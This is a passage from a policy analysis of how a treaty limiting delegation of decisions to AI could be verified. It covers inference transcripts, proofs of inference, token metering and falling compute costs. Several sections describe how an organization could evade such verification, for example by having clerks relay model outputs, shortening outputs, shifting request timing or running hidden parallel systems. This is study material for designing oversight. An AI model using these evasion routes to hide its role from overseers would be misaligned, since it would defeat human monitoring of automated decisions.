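Harack and colleagues describe how such a record could work. Before running a model, the Prover submits an *inference plan* that identifies the model by a fingerprint, lists the chips that will run it and states the rules for its use. These rules can ban topics, limit the number of tokens and differ between groups of users. For a simple rule, such as one that only approved models may run, the plan would need to contain only the fingerprint and the chips' identifiers.

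As the model runs, the system keeps an *inference transcript* that contains at least the model's fingerprint, the input and output tokens, and some details about the exchange.

A *proof of inference* then shows that the model did produce the output in the transcript from the recorded input. The quickest kind is a signature from the chip, like the certificates that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A slower and more robust kind is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically, without revealing the data, that someone carried out a computation correctly. When Harack and colleagues wrote in July 2025, only signatures were fast enough to use at scale.

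Checking every transcript could take too many resources, so the Verifier might check a random sample. A Prover that knew the sample in advance could remove incriminating content from just those transcripts. To prevent this, the Prover first gives the Verifier a *cryptographic commitment* to each transcript, such as a hash, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The Verifier chooses which transcripts to open only after receiving the commitments. The gateway device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would collect the hashes automatically. It would sit on every link between a cluster and the outside world and send the Verifier hashes of the traffic, while the Prover kept the readable text.

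The Verifier doesn't have to read the transcripts it picks, because software could test them in the jointly trusted data center that Harack and colleagues propose. They admit it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one securely enough.

Sampling would take little computation for the office in the earlier example. As with chip inspections, 300 random picks would very probably catch a violation that affected 1% of its transcripts, and one chip running at peak capacity could rerun all 300 in an hour. But if only one of the day's 10,000 transcripts broke the rule, 300 picks would have only a 3% chance of including it.

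### Why deployment is harder to govern than development

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why rules on using models are harder to apply than rules on creating them:

1. People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so it is very difficult to write rules that suit every context.
2. Checking how people use a model probably requires much more private or secret information than checking how a developer trained it.
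3. A small amount of use can be enough for something dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, so a Verifier would have to examine a large share of all use.
4. Most existing methods of checking inference are many times slower than the inference itself.

Researchers have made the most progress on the problem of speed.

### Confirming which model ran

Rerunning the same model on the same input is the obvious way to check a transcript, but the outputs often differ even when everyone is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. That small difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, even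 though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which reports that test, presents a way to check outputs despite this noise. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers that its software generates from a starting value called a *seed*. If the Verifier has the seed, the model and the text, it can work out which token should have come next at every point. More than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. Where they didn't, the Verifier measured by how much its own token had outscored the Prover's. Noise changes the choice only when the scores are close, so a large gap suggests a different model or different settings.

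The researchers tested this on models secretly compressed to four bits per parameter, which saves money and slightly changes the output. Given 300 tokens from an honest model and 300 from a compressed one, the method rated the compressed one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. The method requires no extra work from the Prover. The Verifier has to run the model, but it can process a finished text in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Small changes are harder to catch. For one model, a slight increase in the setting that controls randomness was hard to detect when the honest outputs came from two types of chip.

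Zero-knowledge proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for the 10,000 tokens of one recommendation would take ten months, and the office's model is fourteen times as large.

Other researchers are trying to make the checks need less computation or the outputs more repeatable. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the Prover commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and the Verifier tests only some of them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer reruns parts of the work in a sealed-off area of a chip and accepts small numerical differences. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that drafts tokens the usual fast way, recalculates them in a fixed order and releases only the ones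 that pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six reasons repeated runs differ and argues that engineers could remove all of them, for example by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

Engineers have also begun to build working systems. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. These projects don't show that the methods would hold up against a determined state. But there is no obvious reason in principle why a Verifier could not confirm which model wrote a declared text, so it makes sense to assume it could and ask what would follow.

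### What the record would establish

With such a record, a Verifier could tell which model ran, on which chips, with what input and what result. It could also check compliance with rules on content. If a treaty banned questions about weapons design, software could search the transcripts for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says its methods apply to any rule that can be stated as a measurable property of models, data or code.

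"A person must decide" is not a rule of this kind. Harack and colleagues show why with an example in which someone asks a model to find weaknesses in a piece of software. The request is fine if it comes from a security tester who wants to fix the weaknesses, and misuse if it comes from a criminal who wants to break in. The input and output could be identical in both cases.

An inference plan can partly solve this by restricting such questions to approved users, such as licensed security firms. The transcript would then show whether an approved user had asked. This works as long as the Verifier can infer enough about what users will do from who they are. The Verifier can't do that for delegation, because the same official, with the same login and authority, might study Monday's recommendation and approve Tuesday's without scrutiny.

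A treaty could instead ban models from making any recommendation on matters reserved for people. A Verifier could check compliance from the transcripts, but the ban would cover advice as well as decisions, as Genicot's proposal for credit scores did.

### Following one output

Suppose a model at a benefits ministry reads a claimant's file and writes, "Stop payments on claim 4471," and the payments stop. The transcript contains the file, the instructions and the model's answer. Any of the following could have happened between the answer and the stopped payments.

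| What happened | What the transcript shows | Where the other evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The model sent an instruction to the payment system | The recommendation and the instruction | The payment system's settings |
| A program picked up the answer overnight and stopped the payments | The recommendation | The program's code |
| A clerk copied the answer into the payment system | The recommendation | The clerk's working habits |
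| An official studied the claim and agreed | The recommendation | The official's notes and memory |

In the first case, the transcript does provide evidence of delegation. AI agents act through *tools*, programs that a model can call by writing a request in a set format. The request is part of the model's output, so a complete record would contain it. If the payment system carries out such requests without anyone's approval, the model has made the decision.

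Some companies already protect this kind of evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways to govern inference, reports that Anthropic signs its model's reasoning and that Google signs both reasoning and tool requests. The signatures let each company check that nobody has altered these records between steps, but outsiders can't yet use them to prove where a request came from.

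Even a tool request doesn't settle the matter, because many tools ask a person for permission before they act, as Claude Code did by default until recently. An inspector would have to check how the ministry had set up the payment system. If it required approval, the inspector would again have to work out what the approval meant.

The overnight program is harder to find. It may run on an ordinary server far from any AI chip, and the model's output would be the same without the program. An inspector with access to the payment system could find it in the code, but the record of inference doesn't include the ministry's software.

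A Prover that wants to hide a direct connection can replace it with a person who copies the model's answers. The transcripts would then show a model giving advice. If copying one answer takes 20 seconds, 10,000 answers a day take about 56 hours of typing, which is work for seven clerks. The Prover would have to pay them, and each would know that they only copy and could tell an inspector. But fewer decisions require fewer clerks. If a military command struck a thousand targets in a day, one person could copy all the answers in less than six hours.

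The Verifier might look for text in the ministry's orders that matches the model's outputs. Harack and colleagues doubt that this kind of tracing can be reliable, because a user can change the text before using it. A match would also be weak evidence of delegation, since an official who had studied the claim might paste in the model's wording to save time. Nor would the lack of a match rule out delegation, because a clerk might rephrase the output without having studied the claim at all.

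Transcripts can still reveal that a careless organization has delegated decisions. A prompt might tell the model to answer only "pay" or "stop" because a program will process the reply, which would be strong evidence of delegation. An official's follow-up questions about a missing document would instead suggest that somebody was reading carefully. But a Prover that expected inspectors could reword its prompts and have clerks or another model write follow-up questions.

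The fourth premise therefore needs an exception for models connected directly to whatever carries out the decision. For these models, part of the difference between advice and a decision lies in the computation, and a complete record would capture that part. The exception doesn't help much against a Prover that is willing to have a person relay the model's output instead. Treaty negotiators could still write rules about which tools a model may use, which would be easier to check than a rule about who decides.

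### A second system

So far, we have assumed that the Verifier has a record of all the Prover's inference. In practice, it would have a record of only the systems the Prover had shown it. A ministry could let inspectors watch a model that summarizes files for its officials while another model, in a different building, settles the claims.

Harack and colleagues call this possibility of a secret parallel system the central challenge in verifying an institution's digital infrastructure. More generally, a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one. A limit on delegation requires this second, harder kind of proof, since the state has to show that no AI system anywhere decides the matters the limit covers.

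Some methods can narrow the search. Computer systems are physical, so a Prover could show that a building has no means of communicating except the ones inspectors are watching. This could work for a sealed data center, but it is much less practical for a ministry whose staff carry phones and go home in the evening. Compute accounting can also limit how much undeclared inference is possible, but by the earlier figures, its margins of error leave room for millions of recommendations a day.

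Ansari's ratings show how much depends on the Prover's cooperation. Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as having a "commercial substrate", meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. These include request logs, output filters, limits on tools, and procedures for cutting off a customer. Two more could follow within about three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative.

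Ansari then assessed each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources. Against a state that runs the models itself, three are partly effective and the other seventeen are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms are part of a company's platform, and a state with its own chips and models doesn't need that platform.

The three partial ratings are for proofs from secure hardware, signatures on tool requests and limits on how fast a customer can use a model. Cryptography supports the first two, although a state might obtain the signing keys. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because an organization still needs a platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous for delegation, since an office that needs twenty chips doesn't need commercial scale.

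A researcher made these ratings by judgment rather than by testing. A second person rated the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them exactly the same rating. But the finding about states follows from where the controls are, so it doesn't depend on fine distinctions in the ratings.

### Why researchers leave small uses out

The scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only large-scale use because checking smaller uses could mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Checking smaller uses would also take more precise methods than random samples and estimates, which can miss small violations.

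The paper treats the limit as partly an advantage, because it leaves governments less room for overreach. But it acknowledges that a powerful model might be dangerous even without running at scale, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

Two of the paper's six layers of verification, network taps and security features in chips, could in principle record everything a chip does, even when it does very little. A Verifier might then be able to confirm that a powerful model never leaves a monitored group of chips, for example because its weights are encrypted and only those chips can decrypt them. This could work for a new model that its developer had guarded from the start. It would not work for models that anyone can already download, and a ministry could use one of those to settle claims.

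The scope limit also affects rules that allow no exceptions. The paper's methods could verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a small amount of computing might be enough to break the stricter rule. A promise that people will make every decision to launch a strike allows no exceptions, and neither does Bessent's version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A single exception would break either rule, and it might take twelve seconds on one chip.

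### What a state would have to reveal

States that want to show they are keeping an agreement have to reveal information that can make them less secure. Harack and colleagues treat this *transparency-security tradeoff* as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. An inspector who visits a base to count nuclear weapons may also learn how well the state guards them. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security apparatus protected his regime, which was information foreign powers could use against him.

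The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the Verifier learns beyond what it needs, and how much its spies already know. Records of real decisions are sensitive and reveal much that the Verifier doesn't need. A training transcript may contain trade secrets worth billions of dollars. The transcripts of a military command that consults a model would contain its intelligence reports, the targets it considered and rejected, and what it thought the enemy would do next. A finance ministry's transcripts might show how far it would go to defend its currency. An adversary would want to read these even if it didn't care who had made the decisions.

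Ansari notes a similar problem inside countries. Monitoring individual queries is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and it is unclear whether existing privacy law would allow it in enough detail for enforcement.

The jointly trusted data center is meant to solve this by letting software check transcripts that no foreign official reads. This works well for rules that software can apply, such as a ban on certain topics. To judge whether an officer really weighed a recommendation, somebody would probably have to look at the case itself, including what the officer knew and how much time they had. Harack and colleagues argue that if software cannot judge whether a state used AI weapons lawfully, human evaluators must, and they will inevitably learn things about the state's operations, staff and equipment that they didn't need to know.

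Storage is a risk even if nobody reads the transcripts, because someone might steal them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to reduce the danger:

- Organizations keep their own records and produce them on request.
- The Verifier picks a sample from the hashes, without seeing the contents, and the Prover stores only that sample.
- The Prover deletes the data after a short period, perhaps only days.
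- Organizations with little data simply declare that they have complied.

The last option suits a scheme meant to catch violations that use thousands of chips, because hiding a violation that large would require an impractical number of small organizations to lie. Under a limit on delegation, the same option could exempt the office that the Verifier wants to check.

States could also agree to a fixed delay between inference and verification, as Harack and colleagues suggest, so that the Verifier sees the information only once it is less sensitive. A military command might accept inspection of last year's target lists even if it would never show this week's. The other state would then have to wait a year to find out what it wanted to know, and the Prover would have to keep the transcripts until then. If the Prover deleted them after a few days, investigators could not consult them when a strike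 turned out to have hit a school.

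## What token volumes reveal about automation in an organization

Some governments might let a rival count their officials' exchanges with an AI model, though few would let it read them. *Inference metering* measures how much inference an organization uses, in tokens, operations or chip time, without recording what the text was about. Metering would help a Verifier if organizations that delegate decisions to AI used noticeably more inference than those that don't. The second premise in the argument for pessimism is that delegation needs only small amounts of ordinary inference, so they don't have to use more.

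### Who could run the meter

Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service all produce a usage record for each request. The record counts the tokens the model read and wrote, and can separately list the tokens it used for internal reasoning and those it reused from an earlier request. Providers need these records for billing, so a regulator could probably get them quickly. But an organization that runs a freely downloadable model on its own chips has no provider to report its usage.

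A cloud company could also count the tokens. Amazon passes on the model provider's figures and adds its own billing data. But if a customer rents bare chips and installs its own model, the cloud company knows how many chip-hours the customer used but not how many tokens.

For a state with its own data centers, the Verifier would need a device on site. A box on the network links could count the text going in and out, but would miss any reasoning that stays inside the data center. A power meter would cover all the work, but would measure only the energy used. Ansari rates monitoring energy and cost per request as speculative, since no provider offers it as a governance tool. Finally, the organization could count its own tokens, which takes little effort but requires the Verifier to trust the figures.

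It also matters whether volume is measured in tokens or operations. Producing 5,000 tokens with a 10-billion-parameter model takes a hundredth of the operations that a trillion-parameter model would need. A Prover could therefore cut its operations by 99% by switching to the smaller model, without producing any less text.

### The cost of a million decisions

Suppose a model uses 10^11 parameters for each token. Many large models have more than that in total but use only some of them at a time, so engineers count the *active* parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. If a decision takes 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words of case file and recommendation, it costs

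5,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 10^15 operations.

A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs 2.5 seconds for a decision that takes 10^15 operations. One chip could process a million such decisions in about 29 days. That is a hundred-thousandth of the chip time needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

Each of these assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Some case files run to hundreds of pages, and chips often work far below their peak when generating text because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory.

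| Assumption | Ten times cheaper | Central case | Ten times more expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Tokens per decision | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Useful operations per chip per second | 4 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Chip-days for a million decisions if one assumption changes | 2.9 | 29 | 290 |
| Chip-days for a million decisions if all three change | 0.029 | 29 | 29,000 |

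Even if all three assumptions make the compute estimate too low, about 80 chips could make a million decisions in a year. That is about 29,000 chip-days, or 1% of the training run's chip time. Teams of agents could need the same amount for a million decisions if they used 5 million tokens on each one, a thousand times the central case.

The premise is therefore weakest for an organization that makes millions of decisions and has a team of agents deliberate over each one. A Verifier might well notice that much inference. But the organization could have its agents deliberate less, and accept somewhat worse decisions, to avoid detection. A military command with a thousand decisions to make could still use a team of agents for each one, since they would need only 29 chips for a day.

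Delegation also has to stand out from an organization's other AI use to be visible in token volumes. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal dashboard at Meta recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. In the central case, a million decisions take 5 billion tokens, and Meta's staff used that many about every three and a half minutes.

### Ten thousand agents with no authority

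An organization can also use a great deal of inference without delegating the kinds of decisions a treaty would limit. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

The agents ran for a total of 880,000 agent-hours. Assuming each wrote 50 tokens a second, which is a guess, they wrote about 160 billion tokens, enough for 32 million decisions in the central case. They had to choose which approaches to try and which to abandon, but they had no authority over anyone. A ministry whose model settled a million benefit claims in a year would use about a thirtieth as many tokens. A Verifier who ranked the two by token volume would therefore investigate the mathematicians before the ministry, even though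 only the ministry's model made decisions about people's benefits.

### How researchers recognize automation

In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic tries to measure how much work they hand over. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into five types and grouped them as *automation* or *augmentation*. In automation, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or sends Claude's work back with brief corrections. In augmentation, the user develops the work together with Claude, asks it to check something, or wants to learn.

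In September 2025, Anthropic used this measure and found automation in 77% of business uses of its API, which lets companies connect their own software to Claude. On the Claude website, the share was about half.

A token count could not have produced these figures, because the categories depend on what people wrote. The Index also measures autonomy from the text. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) describes having Claude answer questions about anonymized transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave it. A Verifier would need access to the transcripts to get the same information, and metering was supposed to make that access unnecessary.

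Automation in this sense also differs from delegation. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. A request to translate a document counts as automation, but translations scored among the lowest because the original text largely determines the result.

The way work is classified can change even when people's habits don't. The March edition reports a sharp fall in automation in the API data, which PPC Land, a trade publication, attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. The fall may not mean that companies were taking work back. Anthropic notes in the same edition that Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, each labeled separately. A meter that counted requests would have a similar problem, since one job could appear as one request or as fifty.

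The June edition offers some support for metering. Across types of output, average autonomy and median token use rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. Token use therefore accounts for a little less than half of the variation in autonomy between types of output (r² = 0.46). Conversations that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

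However, that correlation compares apps with explanations, and it is little help in judging how much one organization delegates compared with another. Token use is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

More tokens can mean more human involvement. Conversations about work from the highest-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the lowest-paid third, partly because users took 1.53 times as many turns. For some work, counting people's prompts would be a better measure of their involvement than counting tokens. A blog post typically took 13 exchanges in Anthropic's chat and office products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

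Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who decides. Researchers had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

Token volume would have given only a weak hint of how much control users had handed over. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it controlled most of the planning, compared with about eight when the user controlled most of the execution. But expertise had a similar effect: a typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, and one from a novice led to five actions and 600 words. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work. Among similar tasks and users, output rose by 13%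 with each of the four steps from novice to expert, or about 63% in all. A Verifier who saw long outputs after each prompt could be looking at a user who had handed over control or one who knew exactly what to ask for.

Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone used the code from these sessions, so even a correct list of who decided what during them doesn't show who decided to use the code.

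Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Token counts would have shown how much each company used Claude, but not whose job had changed.

### When tokens become a target

In 2026, staff at several large technology companies used AI to raise their token counts, contrary to our assumption so far that people use AI because they have work for it. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks on an internal AI tool to climb a leaderboard. Amazon had told them that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted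 tokens to meet usage targets.

The leaderboards counted tokens without classifying automation, so a pointless task earned as much credit as a useful one of the same length. Leaderboard rank also had little to do with authority in the company. Neither Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nor its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was among its top 250 users.

According to Fortune (2026), Meta and Amazon soon dropped the tracking because of the useless tasks, and Amazon executive Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." An earlier Fortune (2026) article gives a different reason for Meta, saying that the employee who built the leaderboard took it down two days after the news broke, citing the leak of its data. A separate official dashboard for software engineers reportedly remained.

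A Prover under a delegation limit would usually want a low token count, and could get one with shorter prompts or a smaller model. But it could also benefit from inflating its count before the limit applies. A ministry that ran pointless jobs for a year before the agreement took effect would start with a high baseline, and could later replace those jobs with real decisions without changing its total.

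Budgets can also change token volumes. Fortune reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' token spending. A cap like that could sharply cut a company's token use without returning any decisions to people.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Even when the extra activity is real work, it may have little effect outside the organization. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The comparison group came from the earlier year because many developers in the same period who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately.

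Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code). But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. The gap is wider when counting lines of code instead of commits. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

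Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still had to review changes and prepare releases, and more code did little to replace that work. The data fit a model in which even unlimited automatic coding would increase releases only up to a limit. More new apps also appeared in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

If people are the bottleneck, they may still be deciding what to release, so a large rise in AI activity could be compatible with human control. The data can't confirm this, because a slow reviewer may still approve everything. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. But the gap means a Verifier should not treat an eightfold increase in AI output as an eightfold increase in what AI decides.

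In a benefits office, an AI can cut off a family's income with an output of only a few tokens, such as "Stop payments on claim 4471", if the payment system acts on it.

### Signals that justify a question

A Verifier can still use a token meter to decide where to look. The most useful figure is probably the number of output tokens per employee, because it puts an upper bound on the share of the output that people could have read. At 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, someone who read for an entire 40-hour week would get through 800,000 tokens.

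In some departments, AI agents already write more than the staff have time to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) puts the weekly reading time at 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would cover about 9% of the output.

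This is solid evidence that nobody read everything, though engineers can test a program without reading every line. The same calculation would be more damaging for the office in the earlier example, where the model writes 10,000 recommendations a day of 10,000 tokens each. Reading them all would take 625 people a full working day, so fifty reviewers could not have read most of them. The office could avoid the problem by telling the model to keep each recommendation to 500 tokens. Reading them all would then take 31 people, so the fifty reviewers would have time to read everything, whether or not they did.

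The timing of requests is another clue to automation, because people keep regular hours. In Anthropic's June data, emails and other business correspondence peak between 10 and 11 a.m., and the personal share of conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. A ministry that sends requests at the same rate at 3 a.m. as at 11 a.m. is probably using software to send them. But the software might only be preparing summaries for officials to study the next day. A Prover could also hide the automation by holding its requests until office hours.

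Pauses in agents' work may also help show how much an organization has automated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. Agents that never wait probably don't need anyone's permission, but those that do might be waiting for a timer or for a person who approves everything.

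A sudden rise in volume is the easiest signal to detect but probably the least specific to automation. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A tax office might see a similar surge every spring without delegating any more decisions to AI.

### How far an alarm should move a Verifier

Suppose 100 ministries have promised that people will decide benefit claims, but 20 of them have delegated the decisions to AI. A meter raises an alarm if a ministry's output tokens per employee triple within a year. Assume this happens at 60% of the ministries that have delegated and at 20% of those that haven't, because some of these have started using AI to summarize files or write software. These rates are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

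The meter then raises 12 correct alarms and 16 false ones. After an alarm, the probability that a ministry has delegated is 12 out of 28, or 43%, up from 20% before. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. The Verifier starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by how much more likely an alarm is if the ministry has delegated:

(1/4) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 3/4.

At odds of 3 to 4, more than half of the alarms are false, so an alarm justifies a request for an explanation, and perhaps a visit, but not an accusation.

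Several signals can be combined by multiplying their factors only if the signals are independent. If round-the-clock requests and a lack of pauses were each also three times as likely at a ministry that had delegated decisions, multiplying all three factors would give odds of 27 to 4, or 87%. But a ministry that starts summarizing every file overnight would produce all three signals without delegating any decisions. If the three signals always appeared together, the second and third would add no information, and the probability would stay at 43%.

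The calculation also assumes that ministries don't react to the meter. Suppose the ministries that have delegated decisions to AI shorten their outputs and use more of their tokens during office hours, so that only 25% of them set off the first alarm. The meter then raises 5 correct alarms and 16 false ones, and the probability that a ministry has delegated rises only from 20% before an alarm to 24% after one.

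The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring. At the original rates, it would have lowered the probability that a ministry had delegated its decisions from 20% to 11%. Once the ministries have adapted, 15 of the 79 that set off no alarm have done so, and the probability falls only to 19%.

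## How falling inference costs weaken limits set in compute

Since a high reading on a token meter is grounds only for further questions, a treaty could instead cap how much inference an institution may run in a year. Nobody would have to interpret the readings, because a ministry that can run very little inference cannot delegate many decisions to AI. But the inference needed for each decision keeps falling, so the same cap allows more delegated decisions over time, even if everyone complies with it.

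### The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Let *C* be the annual cap and *c* the inference that a decision of some fixed quality needs when the treaty takes effect. The cap then admits *C*/*c* decisions a year, which we can call *N*. If the inference needed falls by a factor *r* each year, a decision takes *c*/*r*^*t* after *t* years, and the cap admits

*C* ÷ (*c*/*r*^*t*) = *N* × *r*^*t*.

With *r* at 10, a cap that covers a thousand decisions today covers ten thousand next year and a million in three years.

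A compute cap sized for a thousand decisions a year would be extremely tight at first. At the earlier estimate of 2.5 seconds of chip time per decision, it would allow an institution 42 minutes on one chip. An institution that also used AI to translate documents or write software would need a far higher cap, and it could use that extra compute to make many more decisions from the first day.

### Price and computation

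Most estimates of *r* measure prices. The newest is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI. On five standard tests (benchmarks) covering math, science and games of skill, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question.

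But a price can fall because providers accept lower profits, which would not loosen a cap on operations at all. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They found that between April 2024 and November 2025 the price of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year. They then looked at *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download and run, on the theory that competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the chips. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they put at 30% a year. On GPQA Diamond, their figures imply that the annual fall of 5.3 times breaks down roughly as

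1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (cheaper chips) × 3.2 (better algorithms).

Only the last factor loosens a cap on operations. Its estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8, and may be slightly too high for this purpose because some software improvements make better use of a chip without reducing the number of operations.

Gundlach and colleagues do not break down the 3.2 further, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes several methods behind such gains. Better training lets a smaller model match an older, larger one. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. This training happens once, and every later decision takes less compute. A cap on a ministry's inference would not count the training, which a company in another country may have done. Developers can also train models to reason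 more briefly.

Models that use only some of their parameters for each token also need fewer operations. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token. Each token therefore takes about a nineteenth of the operations it would if the model used all its parameters.

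How fast a cap loosens depends on the unit it is set in. The table starts from a cap that allows a thousand decisions. For chips, it uses a newer estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which found that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

| Cap stated in | What loosens it | *r* | Decisions after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Better algorithms | 3.2 | 33,000 |
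| Money spent on chips | Better algorithms and cheaper chips | 4.8 | 110,000 |
| Money spent on inference | All of these and lower profit margins | 5 to 13 | 125,000 to 2.2 million |

An *r* of 10 is realistic for a cap on spending but too high for a cap on operations. The number of decisions allowed under a cap on operations would take about six years to reach a million.

A cap on tokens could loosen at yet another rate. Epoch AI reports that reaching a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The cost fell by only a factor of three, because the newer model cost more per token.

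The rates behind these averages vary widely. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores fell by a factor of 31 a year and that of the lowest by only 1.7, so the newest abilities get cheaper fastest. None of the benchmarks involves deciding a benefit claim. The closest to office work is a set of real software problems, where the data are too thin to rule out no progress at all. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

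### A small model for routine decisions

Meta released its smallest model, Muse Ember, on November 9. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares it with Muse Wonder, Meta's top model at the time. Ember scored 36 and Wonder 44 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compiles from several benchmarks. Wonder cost $6.95 per task, about fifty times as much as Ember's $0.14.

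Wonder is the better model, so that ratio is not an estimate of *r*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 is a closer match for Ember. It scored 37 at $2.39 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page. Ember scored almost as high for a seventeenth of the cost.

For delegation, the overall score may matter less than performance on routine office work. Artificial Analysis reports that Ember and Wonder both scored about 68% on a benchmark of business workflows. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists only 37.8 for Ember on a benchmark of the same name, which is a reason for some caution about the tie. Meta built Ember for "the work agents repeat all day". Box, which tested Ember early, says the model can rate the risk in a contract or screen job candidates against a brief.

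Ember costs $0.10 per million tokens it reads and $0.50 per million it writes. If it reads 4,500 tokens and writes 500 for each decision, a million decisions cost about $700. Extra reasoning would raise the cost, but even ten times that amount would be a trivial expense for a ministry.

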